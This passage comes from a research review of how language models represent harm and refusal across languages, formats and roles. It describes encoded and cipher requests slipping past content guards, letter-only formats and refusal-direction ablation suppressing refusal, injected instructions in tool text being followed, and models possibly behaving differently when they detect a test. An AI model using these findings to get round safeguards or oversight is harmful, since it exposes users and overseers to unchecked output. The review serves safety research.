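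However, the models refused harmless requests more often in low-resource languages (9.9%, or 6.5% without Yoruba) than in high-resource ones (about 1%). A uniform fall in scores doesn't explain this, because it should have made these refusals less common. The scores may have become more spread out, or the models may have refused some requests because they misunderstood them.

The token position also complicates the interpretation. Aziz and colleagues read activations at the final token. If that token is the last template marker, it is the position where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors group by refusal. Both results can still be right, because the AUC measures only the order of the scores. An answered harmful request may be closer to the answered harmless ones and still score higher than most of them.

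Differences in topic could also raise the AUC, because the harmless requests come from Alpaca and aren't matched by topic to the harmful ones. A direction that partly separates topics, such as crime and cooking, would still work on translated requests.

### Recalibration with 32 examples

If low-resource languages mainly need a different cut-off, a few examples should be enough to find it. Aziz and colleagues first tested this with the single direction from high-resource languages. Choosing a new cut-off from one or two examples of each kind often improved classification, and it usually worked better than computing a new direction for the target language from so few examples.

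Their full method has four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages. Together these directions define a space of ten dimensions.
2. Describe each request by its ten coordinates in that space, and train a logistic-regression classifier on examples from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones from the target language.
3. Choose the classifier's cut-off on the same examples.
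4. While the model writes its reply, add the pooled harmfulness direction if the classifier labels the request harmful, and remove it if the label is harmless.

The method doesn't change the model's weights. Aziz and colleagues compared it with two earlier steering techniques, CAST and AdaSteer, after adapting both to the same examples. CAST steers when a score passes a threshold, while AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering for each request. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. The last column shows what they call refusal selectivity, which is the harm gap measured with unmatched harmless requests.

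| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST, with target-language examples | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with target-language examples | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| New method, high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New method, with target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

Neither earlier method does better than no steering, so the new method's 20.5-point improvement over no steering is the more useful comparison. The effect also varies by model. Without target-language examples, the new method raised the difference from 15.3 to 38.6 points in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. With the examples, Llama reached 41.5, so its internal scores evidently don't mean the same thing in every language.

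The method also worked on requests that weren't machine translations of English ones. IndoSafety contains harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, written or edited by native speakers. Steering raised the three models' refusal rates on these requests from 6–16% to 60–89%.

Aziz and colleagues report that steering preserved the models' accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test. But accuracy was between 23% and 35% before and after steering, and guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of ability in these languages.

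### The case for weak representation

Two earlier studies argued instead that models fail in some languages because they separate harmful from harmless requests poorly. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced PolyRefuse, tested 14 languages and found that refusal directions from different languages are nearly parallel. However, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that these directions transfer unevenly for some other low-resource languages.

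To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance to the other requests in its group, and b the average distance to the requests in the other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the average over all requests is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. English scored highest in all three models. The table gives the silhouette score and, in brackets, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

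| Model | English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.32 (82.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.29 (74.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 (0.4%) | 0.29 (1.4%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

Gemma fits the explanation, as its score is lowest in Yoruba. Llama and Qwen don't fit it, because by this measure both separate the groups better in Yoruba than in German, yet they refuse reliably in German and rarely in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is moderate because the harmful requests form a compact group, even though that group is poorly separated from the harmless one.

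Wang and colleagues also found that, in the model's activations, harmful requests that got past refusal lay between refused harmful requests and harmless ones. This agrees with the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that they measured activations where refusal arises, downstream of where the model identifies harm. Poor separation there could mean that the model failed to recognise the harm, or that it recognised the harm but failed to pass that information on.

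Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared the final-layer vectors of seven models, where possible before and after safety training. They measured the overlap between groups with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when two distributions overlap less. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that are d apart, it is

D = d² / (8σ²)

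In the threshold model, D is 9/8 ≈ 1.13 when the means are 3 apart and 0.5 when they are 2 apart. D doesn't change if both means fall by the same amount, so it wouldn't detect a uniform shift in scores.

Verma and Bharadwaj found large differences between languages and concluded that models need safety training in each one. Their evidence is only loosely relevant to refusal in Yoruba or Khmer. They focused on English, Hindi, Chinese and German, none of which is low-resource by Aziz and colleagues' definition. One of their two datasets contained toxic and non-toxic sentences, and the other paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions. A toxic sentence, such as an insult, isn't a request for harmful help. Vectors in the final layer may also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to harm, because the model prepares its next token there.

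The dispute is still open. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* again attributes failures in low-resource languages to insufficient separation.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. The silhouette score uses distances across every dimension, while the AUC that Aziz and colleagues report uses a single direction. If the typical distance is 4 within a group and 8 between groups, the silhouette score is 0.5. If a language then adds variation unrelated to harm, so that every squared distance grows by 48, the distances become √64 = 8 and √112 ≈ 10.6. The silhouette score falls to 0.24, although the scores along the harmfulness direction haven't changed.

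Taken together, the studies best support the view that models retain information about harm in low-resource languages, but that this signal is often too weak to trigger refusal. How far a new cut-off can compensate for the weaker signal depends on the model and the language.

### Failures that neither account explains

Even with the target-language examples, Aziz and colleagues' method left many harmful requests unrefused. They sorted these requests by whether their own classifier had labelled them harmful.

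| Model | Harmful requests still not refused | Of these, labelled harmless | Of these, labelled harmful and steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Most of Gemma's remaining failures, but only a minority of Qwen's, are classification errors that a better cut-off or representation might fix. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even after the researchers added the direction.

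A model's poor command of the language may explain some of these cases. The judge model was instructed to label garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals unless they clearly refused. In Dahir's Somali test, 71% of Qwen's replies to harmful requests were neither clear refusals nor compliance. If Qwen writes Amharic as poorly, some of its apparent action failures are replies that neither refuse nor help. The same problem could lower the refusal rates before steering, so part of the gap between 87.9% and 43.9% may not be a safety failure.

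A second possibility is that refusal in these languages needs something besides a high score along this direction. The experiments also don't show why the scores fall. Fragmented words, poor translations and a lack of training text could all contribute.

### Encoded requests and content guards

A probe trained on plain text can also test whether a model recognises harm in an encoded request. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied such a probe to two content guards, models that read a request and label it safe or unsafe. A guard, like a chat model, can let a harmful request through because of a recognition failure or an action failure. For a guard, an action failure means returning "safe" despite representing the content.

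The two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, each received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on the plain versions and applied it to the encoded ones without retraining. They got each guard's verdict from the same run by comparing its scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so they needed no judge model.

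Before interpreting the probe, they had to show that it was detecting decoded content. Each check reduced the number of encodings on which they could make that claim:

| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Allow for the length of the requests | 6 | 7 |
| Also require a higher AUC than on undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Also test only on requests that the probe hasn't seen | 3 | 4 |

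The ordinary test checks whether the probe's real AUC is higher than the AUCs normally produced by shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless", which is done 200 times. Because the probe could be read at 64 combinations of layer and position, Zhang and colleagues compared the best real result with the best result from each shuffle. A probe could still pass this test just by detecting length, because the harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, a difference that survives encoding. They therefore shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, which gives the shuffled data the same length difference as the real data.

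A guard only returns verdicts and cannot be asked to decode a message, so the researchers tested the general-purpose models the guards are based on. Llama Guard's base model could decode at least some requests in 7 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's in 5. If the guards inherit these limits, at least 10 of Llama Guard's 17 positive results and 7 of WildGuard's 12 must be false, because they come from text the guard cannot decode.

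They set the minimum AUC at the average for the undecodable encodings plus two standard deviations. In their most striking early result, the probe had suggested that Llama Guard represented the harm in 77 of 100 requests written in one simple cipher, though Llama Guard blocked none of them. That result didn't hold up, because Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode the cipher at all.

**Item memory.** The probe might also have memorised individual requests from its training data. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its probe result because of this flaw. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on half of the plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, across 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

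A smaller training set could also lower the AUC. To check this, the researchers tested the same probes, trained on half the data, on encoded versions of requests that were in the training set and requests that weren't. Including a request in training raised its AUC by 0.15 to 0.24 on seven combinations of guard and readable-looking encoding, but by less than 0.05 on undecodable text. The minimum from the second check couldn't have revealed this error, because it came from encodings where memory of specific requests has little effect.

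In one encoding, WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless requests written in plain letters in the same template. WildGuard therefore couldn't have been responding reliably to content there, so the researchers excluded that encoding, leaving three encodings for each guard.

### Eight and seven requests in a hundred

One of the three remaining encodings only changes the order of the words, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control. Another uses look-alike characters, and its estimated number of action failures had a range across the random splits that included zero for both guards. Only the third, which places invisible characters between the letters, had a range entirely above zero.

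In that encoding, Llama Guard represented the harmful content but returned "safe" for about 8 of 100 harmful requests (2 to 16 across the splits). WildGuard did the same for about 7 (2 to 14). Before the check for item memory, the counts were 17 for Llama Guard and 23 for WildGuard.

Chance could account for much of these counts. The researchers counted the harm in a request as represented if the request's probe score was higher than those of 75% of harmless requests in the same encoding. If a guard represented harmful requests exactly like harmless ones, about a quarter of the harmful ones would still pass that cut-off. About 4 of the 17 harmful requests that Llama Guard failed to block could therefore pass by chance, which is half the number counted. About 7 of the 29 that WildGuard failed to block could also pass by chance, which is as many as the researchers counted.

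They regard the counts as lower bounds because a probe tested on requests it has never seen will miss some whose harm the guard does represent. The evidence for the encoding as a whole is firmer. The AUC on unseen requests was 0.77 for both guards, above the minimums of 0.71 and 0.66, so both carry some information about harm in this encoding. The number of individual action failures is uncertain, especially for WildGuard.

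### Why "unmeasured" differs from "not recognised"

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of the true ciphers. Zhang and colleagues record these encodings as unmeasured, because their probe gave no trustworthy evidence of whether the guards could read them. A guard might represent the content at another layer, across several tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

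Full-width letters, which look like ordinary letters with extra space around them, show why a failed probe test shouldn't be recorded as "not recognised". The probe's AUC on Llama Guard was 0.706, just below the minimum of 0.707, so this encoding counts as unmeasured. Yet Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in it, 32 more than it blocked among the harmless ones, so it must have had some information that distinguished the two groups.

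A probe can also score low because the model cannot read the text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes were near chance on five ciphers, with an AUC of about 0.60. After fine-tuning had taught the model to read the ciphers, the same probes reached an AUC of up to 0.99 without being retrained.

### Information that the model may not use

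A probe may extract information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse. Suppose a model's residual stream has two dimensions, and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 5. A harmful request in Khmer produces (1, 6) and a harmless one produces (1, 2). A probe on the second number can separate the two requests, but the model answers both. If the second number were removed, the probe would fail and the model would still answer both.

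The interventions by Aziz and colleagues show that their models can respond to the harmfulness direction in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but not that the weaker signal already present in a Khmer request influences the reply. Zhang and colleagues ran no intervention on the guards and name removing the direction as the next experiment. If the verdicts didn't change, the probe would have found information that the guards don't use.

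## Format and role: what internal readings show

A model may fail to refuse a request written in Yoruba or in a cipher because it reads the text poorly. That explanation is much less likely when the words stay in plain English and only the format changes, such as when a question ends with an instruction to reply with one letter, or a sentence arrives as a tool result instead of a user's message. Such changes can have a large effect. The scaffold template alone made Llama refuse most harmless requests in readable English.

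### Answers of a single letter

Developers often use multiple-choice questions to estimate how much dangerous knowledge a model has. One common set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares this format with an open-ended version in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. To make the open-ended version, the researchers removed the answer options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them.

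Each model was asked every open-ended question eight or ten times. Llama refused in 10.1% of these attempts and Qwen in 1.3%. When the answer options were restored and the models were told to reply only with a letter, both almost always did. Llama did so even for questions it had refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts, and it got those questions right about as often as the ones it had never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows, but not whether it would refuse to explain it.

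To look inside the models, the researchers computed a difference-of-means refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations for each question. These are the results for Llama at layer 11, where the differences were clearest:

| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
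| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| WMDP questions that Llama usually refuses, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, letter only | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

The similarity to the refusal direction falls to about a third of its value for open-ended prompts, close to the level for harmless prompts. The change in angle is small, from about 83° to 88°.

In the open-ended format, the similarity is higher for questions that Llama refuses more often, but in the letter format it is about the same for all questions. The letter format therefore doesn't just lower every question's score by the same amount, as in the threshold model when both means fall, because that would preserve the differences between questions.

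Qwen's scores point the same way, but they are all close to zero and Qwen refused only 67 of the questions even once. Epifantsev and colleagues call the Qwen result suggestive. They didn't measure a separate harmfulness direction, so the experiment shows that the refusal signal is weaker but not whether the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal at the last token of the request, and it could be intact in the letter format.

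### The instruction behind the effect

The researchers used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, to find where in each model the answer emerges. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rises steeply at layers 15–18, while the probability of a refusal in the open-ended format rises gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25. They measured refusal using the token "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

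This timing suggests that a fast process for choosing a letter pre-empts a slower one for refusing. To test this, the researchers ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refuses, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

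The result supports competition only weakly. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because probabilities add up to 1, so when the letters become less likely, the other tokens together become more likely. The ablated heads are also in layers 24–31, well after the correct letter has become likely, while the similarity to the refusal direction is already low at layer 11. These heads probably help to output an answer largely determined in earlier layers. In Qwen, ablating the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back.

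A simpler experiment shows more clearly that the instruction to reply with only a letter, not the list of options, suppresses refusal. When Llama saw the question and its options without that instruction, the probability of "I" was about 0.5 for questions it usually refuses. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction had the same effect, and so did placing it in the system message instead of the user's.

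If alignment is shallow, one-letter replies should show this effect, and giving the model a way to refuse within the format should help. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports that forced-choice questions with only unsafe options often weakened refusal across 14 models, and that adding an option to refuse reduced harmful answers in several of the more capable models.

### Shared components, different answers

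The letter-only instruction changes the task from responding to a question to choosing an option. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how a prompt's form determines which task a model performs, using 17 simple, harmless tasks, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. It compares prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Accuracy on the same antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

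The researchers decoded the output of individual attention heads into words. Some heads produced words that described the task, such as "cities" for the capital-city task or "opposite" for antonyms. On average, descriptions and examples of the same task shared 73% of these heads. A head was included if at least one of its ten most likely words matched a list of task words in at least 10% of the prompts, which is a low threshold.

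Activation patching provided stronger evidence that these heads have the same function in both kinds of prompt. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many capital-city prompts and inserted the average while the model processed the prompt "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. The model then gave the capital more often, and averages from descriptions worked about as well as averages from examples. Averages from a related task, naming the country's currency, didn't have this effect.

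Failed prompts often activated the same heads too weakly. Replacing their outputs with stronger ones from successful prompts corrected some of the wrong answers. It also made other heads, which retrieve the answer itself, more likely to produce the right one.

A second task can also compete with the intended one. In one prompt, the model had to name the producer of the Bluesmobile, but one of the examples paired a North Korean missile with "North Korea", which could be either its producer or its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with this ambiguous example activated the producer-naming heads less and the country-naming heads more.

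Refusal might fail in a similar way. A prompt could activate the usual components too weakly, as the low harmfulness scores in low-resource languages suggest, or it could activate a competing task, as the letter-only instruction may do. But Yang and colleagues didn't test refusal, and even on the tasks they did test, these heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance.

### How models represent who is speaking

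Developers train models to follow instructions under the user tag but to treat a web page under the tool tag as information only. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the model will read. The protection depends on the model representing text according to its tag.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure this. Ordinary conversations are unsuitable training data for these probes because each tag usually appears with its own style of text. User messages look like questions, and a model's reasoning looks like analysis. A probe trained on conversations could therefore learn to detect the style instead of the tag.

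The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They also added filler text so that the position of a passage wouldn't give away its role. Since the words were identical under every tag, the probe could only learn how the tag changes the activations. For a token with activation h, it estimates the probability of role r as

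P(r) = exp(w(r) · h + c(r)) / Σ exp(w(k) · h + c(k))

where the sum runs over all the roles k, and training sets the weights w and constants c. The researchers call the probability of the user role Userness, and name the others in the same way.

They then applied the probes to real conversations, including one with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. In that last case, the Userness of the reasoning was only 2%.

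The same happened with text written by users in 200 conversations, which the researchers placed first under user tags and then under tool tags:

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

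If the tag decided the matter, Userness under tool tags would be near zero. When style and tag conflict, style clearly outweighs the tag.

The tag can still have an effect. Suppose there are only two roles, the style of a user's message adds 4 to the user score, and a tag adds 2 to the score of whichever role it names. Under a user tag, the user score is 6 points ahead, which gives a Userness of 99.8%. Under a tool tag, it is 2 points ahead, which gives 88%. Changing the tag from user to tool narrows the lead by 4 points, but the style keeps Userness high. These invented numbers give almost the same Userness as gpt-oss-20b has in the table.

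For the system role, position matters most. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations and scrambled the order of the turns, then inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. The probe for gpt-oss-20b put the probability that this prompt was system text at only about 5%. The probability was nearly 100% for untagged text at the beginning and fell for later text. This could help explain why models often fail to give a system message priority over a user's, but the researchers tested only one model.

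### Role readings and behaviour

A misread role matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained an outsider's instruction. The instruction stayed the same, but the text around it varied. The model followed the instruction in 2% of trials where the instruction's Userness was lowest and in 70% of trials where it was highest. The surrounding text could also have influenced the model in other ways, so this strong association doesn't prove that Userness caused the difference.

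The probes also had some success with ordinary conflicts between roles. In 160 prompts where the system message and the user's message gave incompatible instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which message the model would follow (AUC 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens).

A later study found the method less reliable. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted it and four other methods to two newer models. Each method had to distinguish 2,000 texts with injected instructions from 1,000 harmless ones. The table gives the AUC for the role probes:

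| Model | All injected texts | Instructions the model followed | Instructions the model resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Role probes are therefore mediocre at detecting injected text in general, but better at detecting injected text that the model follows. The difference is large in Qwen and small in Gemma. The study isn't a direct replication, because Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness instead of Userness and put the outside text in a user message instead of a tool result. They also took some texts that the models initially didn't follow and revised them until the models did, so the followed and unfollowed texts may differ in wording.

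A probe trained only to detect whether an injection was present showed the opposite pattern. In Qwen, its AUC was 0.898 for instructions the model resisted and 0.637 for those it followed. Recognising a suspicious instruction and being influenced by it seem to be separate events, much like recognising harm and refusing.

Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues that found action failures of this kind in Qwen3-8B. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which the model encountered an injection and their probe detected it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but didn't act defensively.

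### When the tag does count

Many models use the role tag, even if style usually outweighs it. Two studies showed this by keeping the text identical and changing only its role.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, presented the same message as the model's own, as the user's and as a system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the model's own message differed clearly from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify which messages were their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was tagged as the model's own, and at most 0.07 otherwise. None of the 12 models without the internal difference could identify their own messages.

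The researchers then edited the activations in six of the seven models. In each layer, they selected the eight directions along which the model's own messages differed most from the user's. When they replaced the values of one of the model's own messages along these directions with those of a user message, the model stopped claiming it as its own. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own more often, though in some cases only slightly. The models still answered questions about the message's content correctly, so the effect wasn't just a result of damaged comprehension.

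These findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, and both studies include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When the style is the same in every condition, only the tag can make a difference. The internal mark that Li and colleagues found also separates the model's own messages from everyone else's. It separates user messages from system messages much less, and Li and colleagues didn't test the tool role, so the mark may do little to distinguish a tool result from a user's request.

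In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models checked a chain of reasoning that contained a wrong step, such as a false multiplication. In the basic condition, the error appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other conditions, the researchers repeated the same claim under another role, which raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the error by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

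Repeating the claim could account for some of that increase, since the claim appears only once in the basic condition. Comparing the other roles with one another avoids this problem. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim 3% of the time when it came as a tool result, 60% when it came from the user, and 87% when it appeared in a block of stored memory in the system message. With 30 problems per condition, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

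### The refusal drop in reasoning models

In a reasoning model's reply, template tokens separate the reasoning from the answer, and refusal can fail at that boundary. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025), earlier work described in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, calls this failure a refusal cliff.

Researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on activations from refusals and normal replies, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. For harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal in poorly aligned models rose to a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, and the models complied. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. The template tokens alone can't explain the drop, because the same tokens produced no sharp drop after harmless requests,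 although the scores for harmless requests start low and have less room to fall.

The meaning of the plateau depends on what the probe detects. The refusals in its training data were replies to harmful requests from AdvBench, while the normal replies came from ordinary conversations, so the probe may partly detect harmful subject matter instead of an intention to refuse. If so, the model still recognises the harm during its reasoning, and the failure would be an action failure.

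To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues scored each attention head at the cliff. If Δh is the vector that one head adds to the residual stream, its score is

s = w · Δh + c

where w and c are the probe's weights and constant. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 0, a head that adds (−2, −1) scores −2, so it pushes against refusal. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The researchers call them refusal suppression heads. The score captures only what a head writes directly, not how later layers use it.

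Ablation showed that these heads affect how often models give harmful answers. Two poorly aligned models, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had given harmful answers to about 32% of JailbreakBench requests. Ablating about 3% of the heads reduced the rate in poorly aligned models to below 10%. The measurements covered only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones. Yin and colleagues caution that the heads may serve other purposes and that models can partly compensate for missing components.

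The reasoning itself contributes to the drop. When the researchers ended it early by inserting the closing marker, the drop was smaller and the models more often refused requests they had apparently recognised as harmful.

### Probes that read the layout

A change of format can cause errors in the researcher's probe as well as in the model. The clearest example is in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave better in safety tests than it does with real users. Several studies found that probes could separate test prompts from everyday ones, and presented this as evidence of evaluation awareness.

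Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, pointed out that test prompts also differ from everyday prompts in format. Many test prompts are multiple-choice questions or set problems, while everyday prompts are conversational. She separated the two factors with a 2×2 design in which test and everyday prompts each appear in both benchmark and casual format.

She trained a standard probe on the usual contrast, test questions in benchmark format against everyday requests in casual format. A second, paired probe learned from all four groups, so that the format no longer gave away the answer. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, at layer 24:

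| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday, rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe almost perfectly tracked the layout. Rewriting everyday requests in formal academic language didn't make it misclassify them, so it wasn't responding to tone. Prompt length can't explain its success in training either, because Devbunova had matched the two groups of training prompts for length.

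The paired probe shows that the activations also contain a signal that doesn't depend on the format. It is less certain that this signal represents being tested. All the everyday requests came from one collection, ShareGPT, and the test prompts came from others, so the probe could have learned differences between the collections. The casual test prompts were also a rough substitute, since they were only the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers wrote both collections to test models.

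Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, extended the work to as many as 37 open models. They asked the models directly whether a prompt was a test. Llama-3.1-8B's AUC was 0.644 on chat transcripts but 0.491, slightly below chance, on Devbunova's 2×2 data. The best model reached only 0.622. The models' own answers therefore also depended heavily on format.

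Their activations separated the groups more reliably. On another set of questions, rewording reduced Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. But the probe could have relied on each question's subject, which rewording doesn't change.

Nayan and colleagues also measured how such cues affect responses to harmful requests. Across 35 models, the average compliance rate was 18.0% for the original requests. It fell to 13.2% when models were told in the prompt that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If models behave better under test, one would expect the first drop but not the second, larger one.

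Steering Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction that separated tests from ordinary use changed how often the model answered harmful requests. It answered fewer when steered towards ordinary use and more when steered towards tests, with a change of up to 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect, so this direction does influence refusal in the model. But the effect is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

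## Interventions: does one direction control refusal in every language?

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show whether the model uses the information found in its activations. Researchers change the activations and keep the request the same, so any difference in the reply must come from that change. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that researchers often use interventions as the final test of a feature, even one they found by correlation.

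Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. If a model has two separate routes to refusal, either could be sufficient without being necessary, because the model could still refuse by the other.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that passed both tests in each of 13 open chat models, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions, tried them on a small validation set, and kept the one that did best in both tests while changing other behaviour as little as possible. The final tests used 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones.

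With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The warning may mean that the direction represents harm rather than just triggering words of refusal, although refusals often come with a reason of this kind. Arditi and colleagues say the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

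Yang, Meier and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that a single direction controlled refusal less fully in one reasoning model, because the model's written reasoning also helped determine whether it refused.

### Transfer between languages

Wang and colleagues created PolyRefuse to test whether the direction works outside English. They used Google Translate to translate the English requests from Arditi and colleagues' study into 13 languages: German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. In each language, they computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tried interventions on 572 other harmful ones. They translated the replies back into English for WildGuard and counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance.

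Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B complied with fewer than 30% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance substantially in all the languages. Even in Yoruba, where there was less room for an increase, Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%.

English might have been a special case, since models' representations of concepts are often biased towards it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models had mostly refused. The researchers call these three languages "safety-aligned", but Qwen had complied with 21% of harmful requests in Thai, so a direction can work in other languages even when it comes from one where refusal is far from perfect.

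Adding the directions brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most languages. This is limited evidence of their effect because some compliance rates were already low. Without them, Gemma complied with at most 7.9% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba. Yoruba is a stronger test because Gemma's compliance started at 58%, and adding the English direction reduced it to 28%.

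Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by the geometry of the directions, which are nearly parallel across languages. Suppose a Thai request produces a refusal signal of strength s along the Thai direction v, and researchers remove the English direction u instead. Both directions have length 1, and c = u · v is their cosine similarity. The signal that remains along v is

s − s(u · v)² = s(1 − c²)

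Removal leaves 19% of the signal when c = 0.9, 75% when c = 0.5, and all of it when c = 0. A poor match is less of a problem for addition, because adding λu raises the score along v by λc, and researchers can compensate for a smaller c with a larger λ.

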